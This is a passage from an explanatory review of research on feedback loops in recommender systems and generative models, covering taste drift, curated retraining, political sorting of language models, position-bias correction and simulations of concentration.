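For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. They think the rise may reflect people learning to use the model for more purposes. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

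They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. On one alternative measure, it turned upwards at one switch, possibly by chance. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower after switches on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure.

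Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, because other changes over time could have affected the trends and they don't know why the drops occurred. Even if the new versions caused the drops, the feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version may have different abilities or a different style, which can change what people ask whether or not it was trained on their earlier messages. Messages to a chatbot are also more direct evidence of how people use it than of what they believe.

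### Retraining on the outputs that people pick

Image and text generators can go through the same loop when developers train them on the outputs that users liked best. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) models this loop with fixed average tastes, which gives a baseline for seeing what changing tastes add. Raters can still disagree with each other and choose inconsistently. In each round, they see K outputs at a time and pick one, and the model trains on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies the odds between two outputs by a constant, as in the feed under replacement.

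Zhao and colleagues proved that a model trained only on such picks ends up producing only the outputs with the highest average utility. Disagreement among raters does not prevent this, and can even determine which output remains, because an output's average utility is the average of the exponential of its ratings. Suppose one output always gets a rating of 0, and another gets 1 or −1 with equal chance. Both have the same average rating, but the first has an average utility of 1 and the second has (e + 1/e)/2, or about 1.54, so with very large K the second output's odds grow by 54% per round.

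If several outputs tie for the highest utility, they keep their initial proportions. An arbitrarily small change in tastes can break the tie and eventually leave only one of them, so even a slight effect of exposure on tastes could matter. Mixing in reference data, such as a fixed set of real images, removes this instability if it makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs raters choose among. The threshold is half for two outputs and 90% for ten. Whether the process converges with less reference data is an open question.

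*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* lets people's tastes change as well. After each round, they move a small fraction of the way towards the average features of the model's new outputs. Without reference data, any single output can become permanent, with tastes fully adapted to it. The paper proves this "winner lock-in" only for outputs already far ahead. If outputs fall into categories with no features in common, the proof requires the winner to start with at least 87.5% of production and tastes to be close to it already.

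In the paper's main experiment, an image generator starts with about 10% of its output in each of ten categories. When users initially preferred airplanes, the airplane share rose to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats came to dominate. These starting preferences were extreme and changed by only 1% of the remaining distance per round. By the model's formula, even fixed preferences this strong would raise the airplane share from 10% to about 94% in one round. The experiment therefore shows that selection can make one category dominate, but not that changing tastes can turn a slight preference into dominance.

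When real images made up 90% of the training data, the categories stayed close to equal from both starting points. At the experiment's settings, the paper's theorem guarantees a single outcome only if user-selected images make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment suggests that much larger shares can also be stable.

### Political sorting

Sampled preferences can also change because different people give the feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people choose language models that fit their politics, each model learns from its own users, and the growing differences between models affect later choices. An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans supports the first step. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats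 were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants were paid for accurate answers.

To test the learning step, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on opinion surveys. One copy's feedback came from 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's from the reverse mix. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average than the other copy.

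The size of the effect depended heavily on the training. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the differences may be random, because the main experiment did not include any pairs trained on the same mix. In a smaller test with one run per condition, copies with separate audiences differed on 32% of questions, compared with 4% when both learned from the whole population.

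Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the full loop with 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences between the models grew, and the models mostly kept their original left-to-right order. Randomly reassigning the feedback among models almost eliminated the effect. The data on human choices are compatible with either growing or stable differences, depending on how large people perceive the political differences between models to be. Nobody has yet tested whether people would choose between models based on the differences such feedback creates.

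### Separating changed tastes from changed exposure

Suppose A's share of likes in the feed has risen from 52% to 76.5%. This would happen if A's exposure rose to 75% and tastes stayed the same, or if A's exposure rose only to 71% while approval changed to 57% for A and 43% for B. We can't tell these cases apart from likes alone. As *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) notes, a click shows that someone saw an item, but we don't know which items people saw and passed over.

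A service that records every showing can divide likes by showings, but the resulting rate may still mislead. Suppose half the audience likes A 62% of the time and the other half 42%, for an average of 52%. If the recommender learns to show A only to the first half, A's measured approval rises to 62% although nobody's taste has changed. Many methods treat the probability of a click as the probability of exposure times the probability that the item is relevant to the person. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) points out that this assumes relevance is independent of exposure given the known features. Both personalisation and changing tastes can violate that assumption.

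Asking people about their preferences can show whether exposure changes them only if researchers ask more than once. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares stated preferences, recorded exposure and clicks in a news app. The category that readers clicked most was among their stated preferences 77% of the time, but the data contain only current preferences.

A better approach is to compare people with similar tastes who received different recommendations, as *No data?* (2020) explains in a study of a vehicle marketplace. Randomisation creates such groups. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as scripted shows, in place of others. The experiment measures how exposure affects viewing, but people may watch more of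 what they see more often without liking it any better.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) also follows users of a short-video platform after a temporary, randomly assigned promotion ended. Higher engagement afterwards would show that the effect outlasted the promotion, but not that tastes had changed. The recommender had also learned from the extra responses and might still be showing users more of the promoted content. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) avoids part of this problem by replacing users' personal preference weights with random ones, which breaks the link between their tastes and what they see. But those users also saw posts that were less popular than those shown to the control group, so the treatment changed more than personalisation.

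To isolate a change in taste, a service could randomly assign people to see 90% or 10% A posts for some weeks, then show everyone the same random mix and compare approval. If tastes are fixed, both groups should like A equally often. With κ = 0.1, 56% of the first group and 48% of the second would like it, and about 600 people per group, rating one post each, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At κ = 0.04, the level above which B can keep a large enough lead, the service would need about 3,800 people per group. Repeating the comparison later would show whether the change lasts. For chatbots, Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers run randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers.

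## What the models imply for ranking and recommendation systems

The quantities in these models correspond to ordinary engineering decisions. A service decides what to log, how often to retrain its recommender, how much history to train on, and how to turn the resulting scores into positions on a page.

The number of likes between two retrainings is the round size N, and the span of the training data is the memory. Suppose a service retrains every month on the latest four months of likes and sets exposure in proportion to them. On average, the likes are two and a half months older than the exposure they determine. Without noise, A's odds grow by a factor of 13/12 every two and a half months, so A needs about 12 years to go from 50% to 99% of exposure. Retraining every day on the latest four months would shorten this to nine and a half years, and retraining every day on only the latest day's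 likes would shorten it to 58 days. The speed at which a real preference is amplified therefore depends much more on how long old data stay in the training set than on how often the service retrains.

How a recommender turns scores into positions determines how strongly exposure responds to differences in score. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that most recommenders predict how likely a person is to engage with each item and then sort the items by that prediction. People pay most attention to the top of the list, so a small difference in scores can become a large difference in visibility even if every prediction is accurate. If all visitors see the first of two posts and half of them see the second, the first gets two thirds of the views, whether its score is higher by four points or by a hundredth of a point.

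### Counts, rates and the apparent best

A service can score each kind of post by its number of likes or by its likes per showing. If it uses likes per showing, it can divide exposure in proportion to the scores or give all of it to the highest-scoring kind.

| Exposure rule | A's exposure in the long run | Likes per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to likes in the latest round | 100%, or 0% if chance favours B | 52 or 48 |
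| Proportional to correctly estimated approval rates | 52% | 50.1 |
| Everything to the higher estimated rate | 100%, or 0% if the estimates are wrong | 52 or 48 |

Setting exposure in proportion to approval rates moves A's share to 0.52/(0.52 + 0.48) = 52% in one step, however large B's head start was, because approval rates don't depend on past exposure. Estimating the rates from 100 showings of each kind adds only a small error, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points in A's share. This error shrinks over time because the service keeps showing both.

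The proportional rule gains almost nothing from what it learns, since an even split would already earn 50 likes per 100 showings. That gives a service a reason to show only the apparent best, but then it may pick the wrong one. If it tests each kind with n showings, the difference between the two observed rates has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about √(0.4992/n). The chance that B leads is therefore

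$$\Pr(\text{B leads}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{0.4992/n}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 29% for n = 100 and 3.7% for n = 1,000. To bring it down to 1%, the service needs about 1,700 showings of each kind.

If the service keeps updating its estimate for the post it shows, it can correct some of these mistakes. If B led because it was lucky in the test, further showings bring its estimate down towards 48%, and the service switches to A once B's estimate falls below A's. But if A was unlucky and scored only 45%, B stays ahead indefinitely at 48%, and A's estimate never changes because nobody sees A again. The chance that B stays in front permanently is about 16% for n = 100 and 0.3% for n = 1,000, based on a random-walk calculation that gives this chance as twice the square of B's chance of leading after the test.

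A small amount of exploration solves this problem and loses few likes. If the service divides 2% of showings evenly between the posts and gives the rest to the one that appears best, the trailing post gets 1% of showings. A feed that collects 10,000 likes a day from about 20,000 showings would show the trailing post 200 times a day and gather 1,700 new observations within nine days. Once A is in front, this exploration loses 0.04 likes per 100 showings.

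### Correcting for position and exposure

Dividing likes by showings works only if the service knows what people saw. With a ranked list, it usually knows only where it placed each item. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) defines the position bias of a slot as the chance that a person notices an item there. Researchers often model this chance as inversely proportional to a power of the slot's rank.

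The standard correction weights each response by the inverse of the item's chance of being seen. Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with item B in the first slot, which everybody sees, and item A in the second, which half of them see. If 48% of the people who see B like it and 52% of the people who see A like it, the expected number of likes is 480 for B and 260 for A. Counting each of A's likes twice gives 520, which correctly ranks A above B.

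With a preference this small, the correction has to be accurate. If only 46% of visitors see the second slot but the service assumes 50%, A's corrected total is 478 and B stays ahead.

The correction also adds variance. If a person sees A with probability π and the service estimates A's approval rate from v visits, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{a}{\pi}-a^2\right).$$

With 10,000 visits, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.5 points if everyone sees A, 2.2 points if 10% do and 7.2 points if 1% do. At 1%, each like is counted a hundred times, so a few extra likes change the estimate a lot. If the service could log actual views, it could instead divide A's likes by its roughly 100 views, which would reduce the standard deviation to 5 points. Neither method works if nobody sees A (π = 0), because there are no likes to weight, so every option needs some exposure.

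Because of the variance and the difficulty of estimating π, Dzhoha and colleagues used another method at the online retailer Zalando. During training, they gave the ranking model each item's position as an input so that it could learn the effects of position and relevance separately. When ranking items for customers, they set the position to a default value. They trained the model on 250 million browsing and search sessions.

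In a live test lasting several weeks, the average popularity of the top six recommended items fell by 5.7%. The share of the catalogue that accounts for the first 10% of interactions rose by 3.1%. Engagement and financial results did not change significantly. In offline tests, letting the model attribute more to position reduced popularity by up to 14.7%, but also lowered a position-corrected measure of relevance by 2.7%.

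This is good evidence that a retailer can reduce concentration slightly without noticeably hurting short-term results. It is weaker evidence about lock-in, because a few weeks is too short to show how the correction would affect the catalogue over years of retraining.

### Simulated recommenders

Most research on the full loop uses simulations, because outsiders can rarely experiment on a real service for long enough. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, started from an urn model with two products, A and B. Without a recommendation, a customer buys A with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more among similar customers, and the customer accepts with probability r. A's long-run share is then p(1 − r) + r if A stays in the lead and p(1 − r) if B does.

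For p = 0.52, B can keep a permanent majority once customers accept more than about 4% of recommendations. Fleder and Hosanagar's formula implies that, from an even start, B ends up with the majority in 32% of runs if customers accept 10% of recommendations and in 44% if they accept 25%. In those runs, B's share of sales is 53% and 61%, respectively. B can keep its majority because of the same jump at one half that lets a worse option stay on top of a ranked list.

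They then simulated 50 customers and 50 products with working recommendation algorithms. A standard collaborative filter, which recommends what similar customers have bought most, raised the Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81. This is equivalent to going from sales spread evenly over 14 products to sales spread evenly over nine or ten. A version that penalised popular products raised it only to 0.74. With this version, each customer bought a wider range of products (1.83 on average instead of 1.67), but total sales became more concentrated because different people discovered the same products.

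The comparison also depends on what the recommender replaces. A list of the five bestsellers produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so replacing such a list with either recommender would make sales less concentrated.

Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step. When recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations but later returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except a random one made users more alike than the ideal, without making them like their choices correspondingly more. The users who lost most tended to be those whose choices had become most similar to someone else's. Retraining may not explain the whole difference, because the start-up data covered 50 steps in the single-training set-up and only ten in the repeated-training one.

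In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran three recommenders for 20 iterations on a million film ratings from 6,040 people. The average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the recommenders covered less of the catalogue. The genres in women's profiles shifted more than those in men's, which the researchers attribute to men having supplied three quarters of the ratings. They stress that people's tastes may not have changed along with their profiles. The simulated users picked films only by their rank in the list, so their choices could not correct a poor ranking.

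### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used real purchase histories from 2,191 Amazon customers, with 1,561 product categories as the items. The simulation ran for 24 months and retrained each recommender every month on the latest four months of data. At each purchase, a customer followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose from a mix of generally popular, personally familiar and unknown items.

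After 24 months, the average Gini coefficient within a customer's purchases was 11% to 35% lower at full adoption than at no adoption, so individuals spread their purchases more evenly. For most recommenders, however, total purchases became more concentrated. LightGCN had the strongest effect, reducing collective diversity by 28% and making customers' purchase histories 110% more similar, because at full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the study, was the exception. At full adoption, collective diversity was about the same as without recommendations, and customers' purchase histories were less similar.

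Lee and Hosanagar also found broader individual choice alongside narrower total demand in a field experiment on a retail site. Barlacchi and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their results.

A follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), suggests a less favourable reading of the individual results. It simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, again for 24 months, and tested eight recommenders trained on longer histories. In the first year, monthly retraining used all the data so far, and after that it used the latest 12 months plus the original training data.

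At the end of the simulation, higher adoption was again associated with more diverse individual choices, especially in music. But at each adoption rate, individual diversity fell throughout the simulation. The researchers conclude that recommendations raise the level from which diversity declines but don't stop the decline.

The decline was similar at all adoption rates, so the recommender is probably not its main cause. In the simulation, customers who ignore recommendations also favour items they have bought before, which creates a separate feedback loop. The diversity measure may also contribute, because it covers a person's whole history and counts a short history in which every item appears once as perfectly diverse. As the history grows, some items appear more often than others, and measured diversity can fall even if the person's habits stay the same.

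Total demand on Amazon became much more concentrated with some recommenders. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 without adoption and 0.95 with full adoption, equivalent to purchases being split equally among 72 categories instead of 420. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, coffee purchases rose by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86%. In music, total demand changed much less. The top artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them.

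Concentration grew more slowly towards the end of the simulations, and Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that it approaches a limit. A Gini coefficient of 0.95 is close to the maximum of one, so some slowing was inevitable.

In the full-adoption runs, customers pick from a list of 20 items with probabilities proportional to the recommender's scores, so their choices give the recommender no new information about what they like. The results therefore measure how strongly an algorithm reinforces its own output. The setup is closer to the YouTube model, in which users watch whatever the system suggests, than to a feed in which people prefer A.

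### Recommenders that use language models

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated five rounds of feedback in three recommendation systems that each used a language model. The model invented additional user choices for training in the first system, wrote profiles of users and items in the second, and recommended items directly in the third. The data came from film ratings, Amazon books and the review site Yelp, and by default the simulated users consumed everything the system recommended.

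On all three datasets, the first two systems recommended items that were more popular than those people had chosen. The third did not, but between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were for items that did not exist in the data. The popularity of the recommended items tended to increase from the first round to the last.

Park and colleagues examined which item in each user's history received the most attention in the third system's language model. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system had recommended earlier. That share fell to 45% to 65% when real choices replaced half of the recommended items. On the film data, the system became 24% better at predicting people's choices over the five rounds when it learned from this mixture, but up to 6% worse when it learned only from its own recommendations.

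The attention figures may mostly reflect a bias toward recent entries. If the model simply gave most weight to the latest items, replacing half of them with real choices would lower the figure to about 45%, the bottom of the observed range. This bias would still matter for the feedback loop, because a system that relies on the latest entries has a short memory even if its input contains a long history.

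### When concentration reflects quality

A high Gini coefficient does not show that a feedback loop has made recommendations worse. Chaney and colleagues point out that even ideal recommendations make people's choices somewhat alike, because people share some tastes. If everyone likes one song much more than the others, a good recommender should play it often. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, customers found better-matched products when recommendations only informed them about products they didn't know. When recommendations also drew strong attention to an item, customers bought more but often passed over a product that would have suited them better.

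A better test is whether the leading items still do better when people see the other items just as often. The concentration found on Amazon mostly fails a weaker version of this test, because more concentrated recommendations were not more accurate. On the real data from before the simulation, SGL was the most accurate of the eight recommenders and covered 71% of the product categories, while SpectralCF was considerably less accurate and covered less than 2%. In Kalimeris and colleagues' test on Facebook, showing people less of what the ranking favoured even raised engagement.

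An average can hide a small audience that strongly prefers something else. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 210 users and three creators. The first creator is the favourite of 200 users, ten much prefer the second, and hardly anyone likes the third. If each user sees only their favourite, the first creator gets 95% of exposure and the second 5%. Creators are likely to leave if their exposure is below 10%. Once the second creator leaves, the best available match for the ten users falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on a scale from zero to one.

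The service could guarantee every creator 10% of exposure. This gives the second creator a good chance of staying, but it also forces users to see the third creator's work and lowers immediate satisfaction by about 13%. If the service instead makes each creator's guarantee proportional to how much users like their work, it can give the second creator 10% and the third practically nothing, which lowers immediate satisfaction by about 3%.

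De Pasquale and colleagues do not consider the second rule always better. The third creator might be the only one who represents a certain viewpoint, or might improve with more support. They also suggest applying such guarantees over days or weeks instead of to every ranking. The service can then boost a creator only when their exposure falls behind schedule, and can catch up when interested users are online.

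### From one shared loop to many personal ones

A service that keeps a separate mix for each person has much less data per decision, so chance matters more. It may collect 10,000 likes a day in total but only ten from any one user.

Suppose a million people each like A 52% of the time and B 48% of the time. The service tests each kind 100 times on every person, then shows each person only the kind they liked more often in the tests. About 290,000 people will see only B. A gets 71% of exposure across the service, so both kinds are well represented in the totals even though each person sees only one. A Gini coefficient for total consumption would not detect this lack of variety for each person.

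Personalisation works better when individual tastes are strong. If someone likes A 70% of the time and B 30%, a system that shows them each item ten times will pick the wrong one only about 3% of the time. An overall preference of 52% to 48% may well come from many such people with opposite tastes, and one shared feed would serve nearly half of them badly.

Collaborative filters take an intermediate approach, pooling data from people with similar histories. This gives each decision more data, but an early chance event can then affect the whole group. Fleder and Hosanagar's urn represents such a group. An operator should therefore measure concentration for individuals, groups of similar users, and the whole service.

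### Measuring memory, steepness and exploration

An operator can estimate most of the model's parameters from a copy of the system. Each time the system shows an item, the operator needs to log the item, its position, the probability of that showing and the version of the recommender that chose it. Chaney and colleagues recommend logging, at a minimum, information about the recommender alongside people's behaviour.

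The operator can measure the system's memory by adding 100 invented likes for A to a copy of the log, retraining a copy of the model on it and checking how A's exposure changes. If exposure is proportional to likes and the two kinds of post are about even, m extra likes raise A's share by about m/(2n), where n is the number of likes that effectively determine exposure. A rise of one percentage point from 100 likes means n is about 5,000. Repeating the test with likes dated a week, a month and a year ago shows how quickly old feedback loses influence. If the date makes no difference, the service accumulates feedback without discounting older likes.

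A similar test measures how steeply exposure rises with likes. The operator raises A's likes in the copy by 10% and compares the odds of A being shown before and after. If the odds also rise by 10%, exposure is proportional to likes. If they rise by 21%, exposure follows the square of likes, and either option can lock in. With a steep rule like this, the operator has to divide the exposure change in the memory test by the exponent, which is 2 for the square. Ranked lists need more tests with nearly tied items, because an item's exposure may not change until two items swap places.

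The operator can use the same copy to test whether the service responds to counts or approval rates. If the operator raises A's likes and showings by 10% each, a service that uses approval rates should give A the same exposure as before. If A's exposure rises, past exposure is still increasing later exposure.

The operator can estimate the exploration rate ε from how often the service shows items with no likes on record, since such an item gets a fraction ε/2 of showings in the two-option feed. The operator can then check whether the feed collects at least one exploratory like per round, the level below which near-monopolies are common. People also reach items that the recommender ignores through searches and direct links, so the operator should count responses from those channels separately.

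To learn how people would react to a different feed, which a copy can't reveal, the service can show A and B at random in a small part of its traffic. Using 1% of 20,000 daily showings, it would show each option 1,700 times in 17 days, enough to identify the preferred option 99% of the time. If people prefer A in the random traffic but the main feed mostly shows B, the feedback loop has promoted the less preferred option.

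The service can test whether that lead would last by running two versions of the feed with separate, randomly chosen audiences. One starts with A at 90% of exposure and the other with B at 90%. Each version must learn only from its own audience, because a shared log would make the two more alike regardless of how the feedback loop behaves. If the versions approach the same mix, how quickly the gap closes shows how long an early lead lasts. If the gap stays the same or widens, the starting mix still determines what people see.
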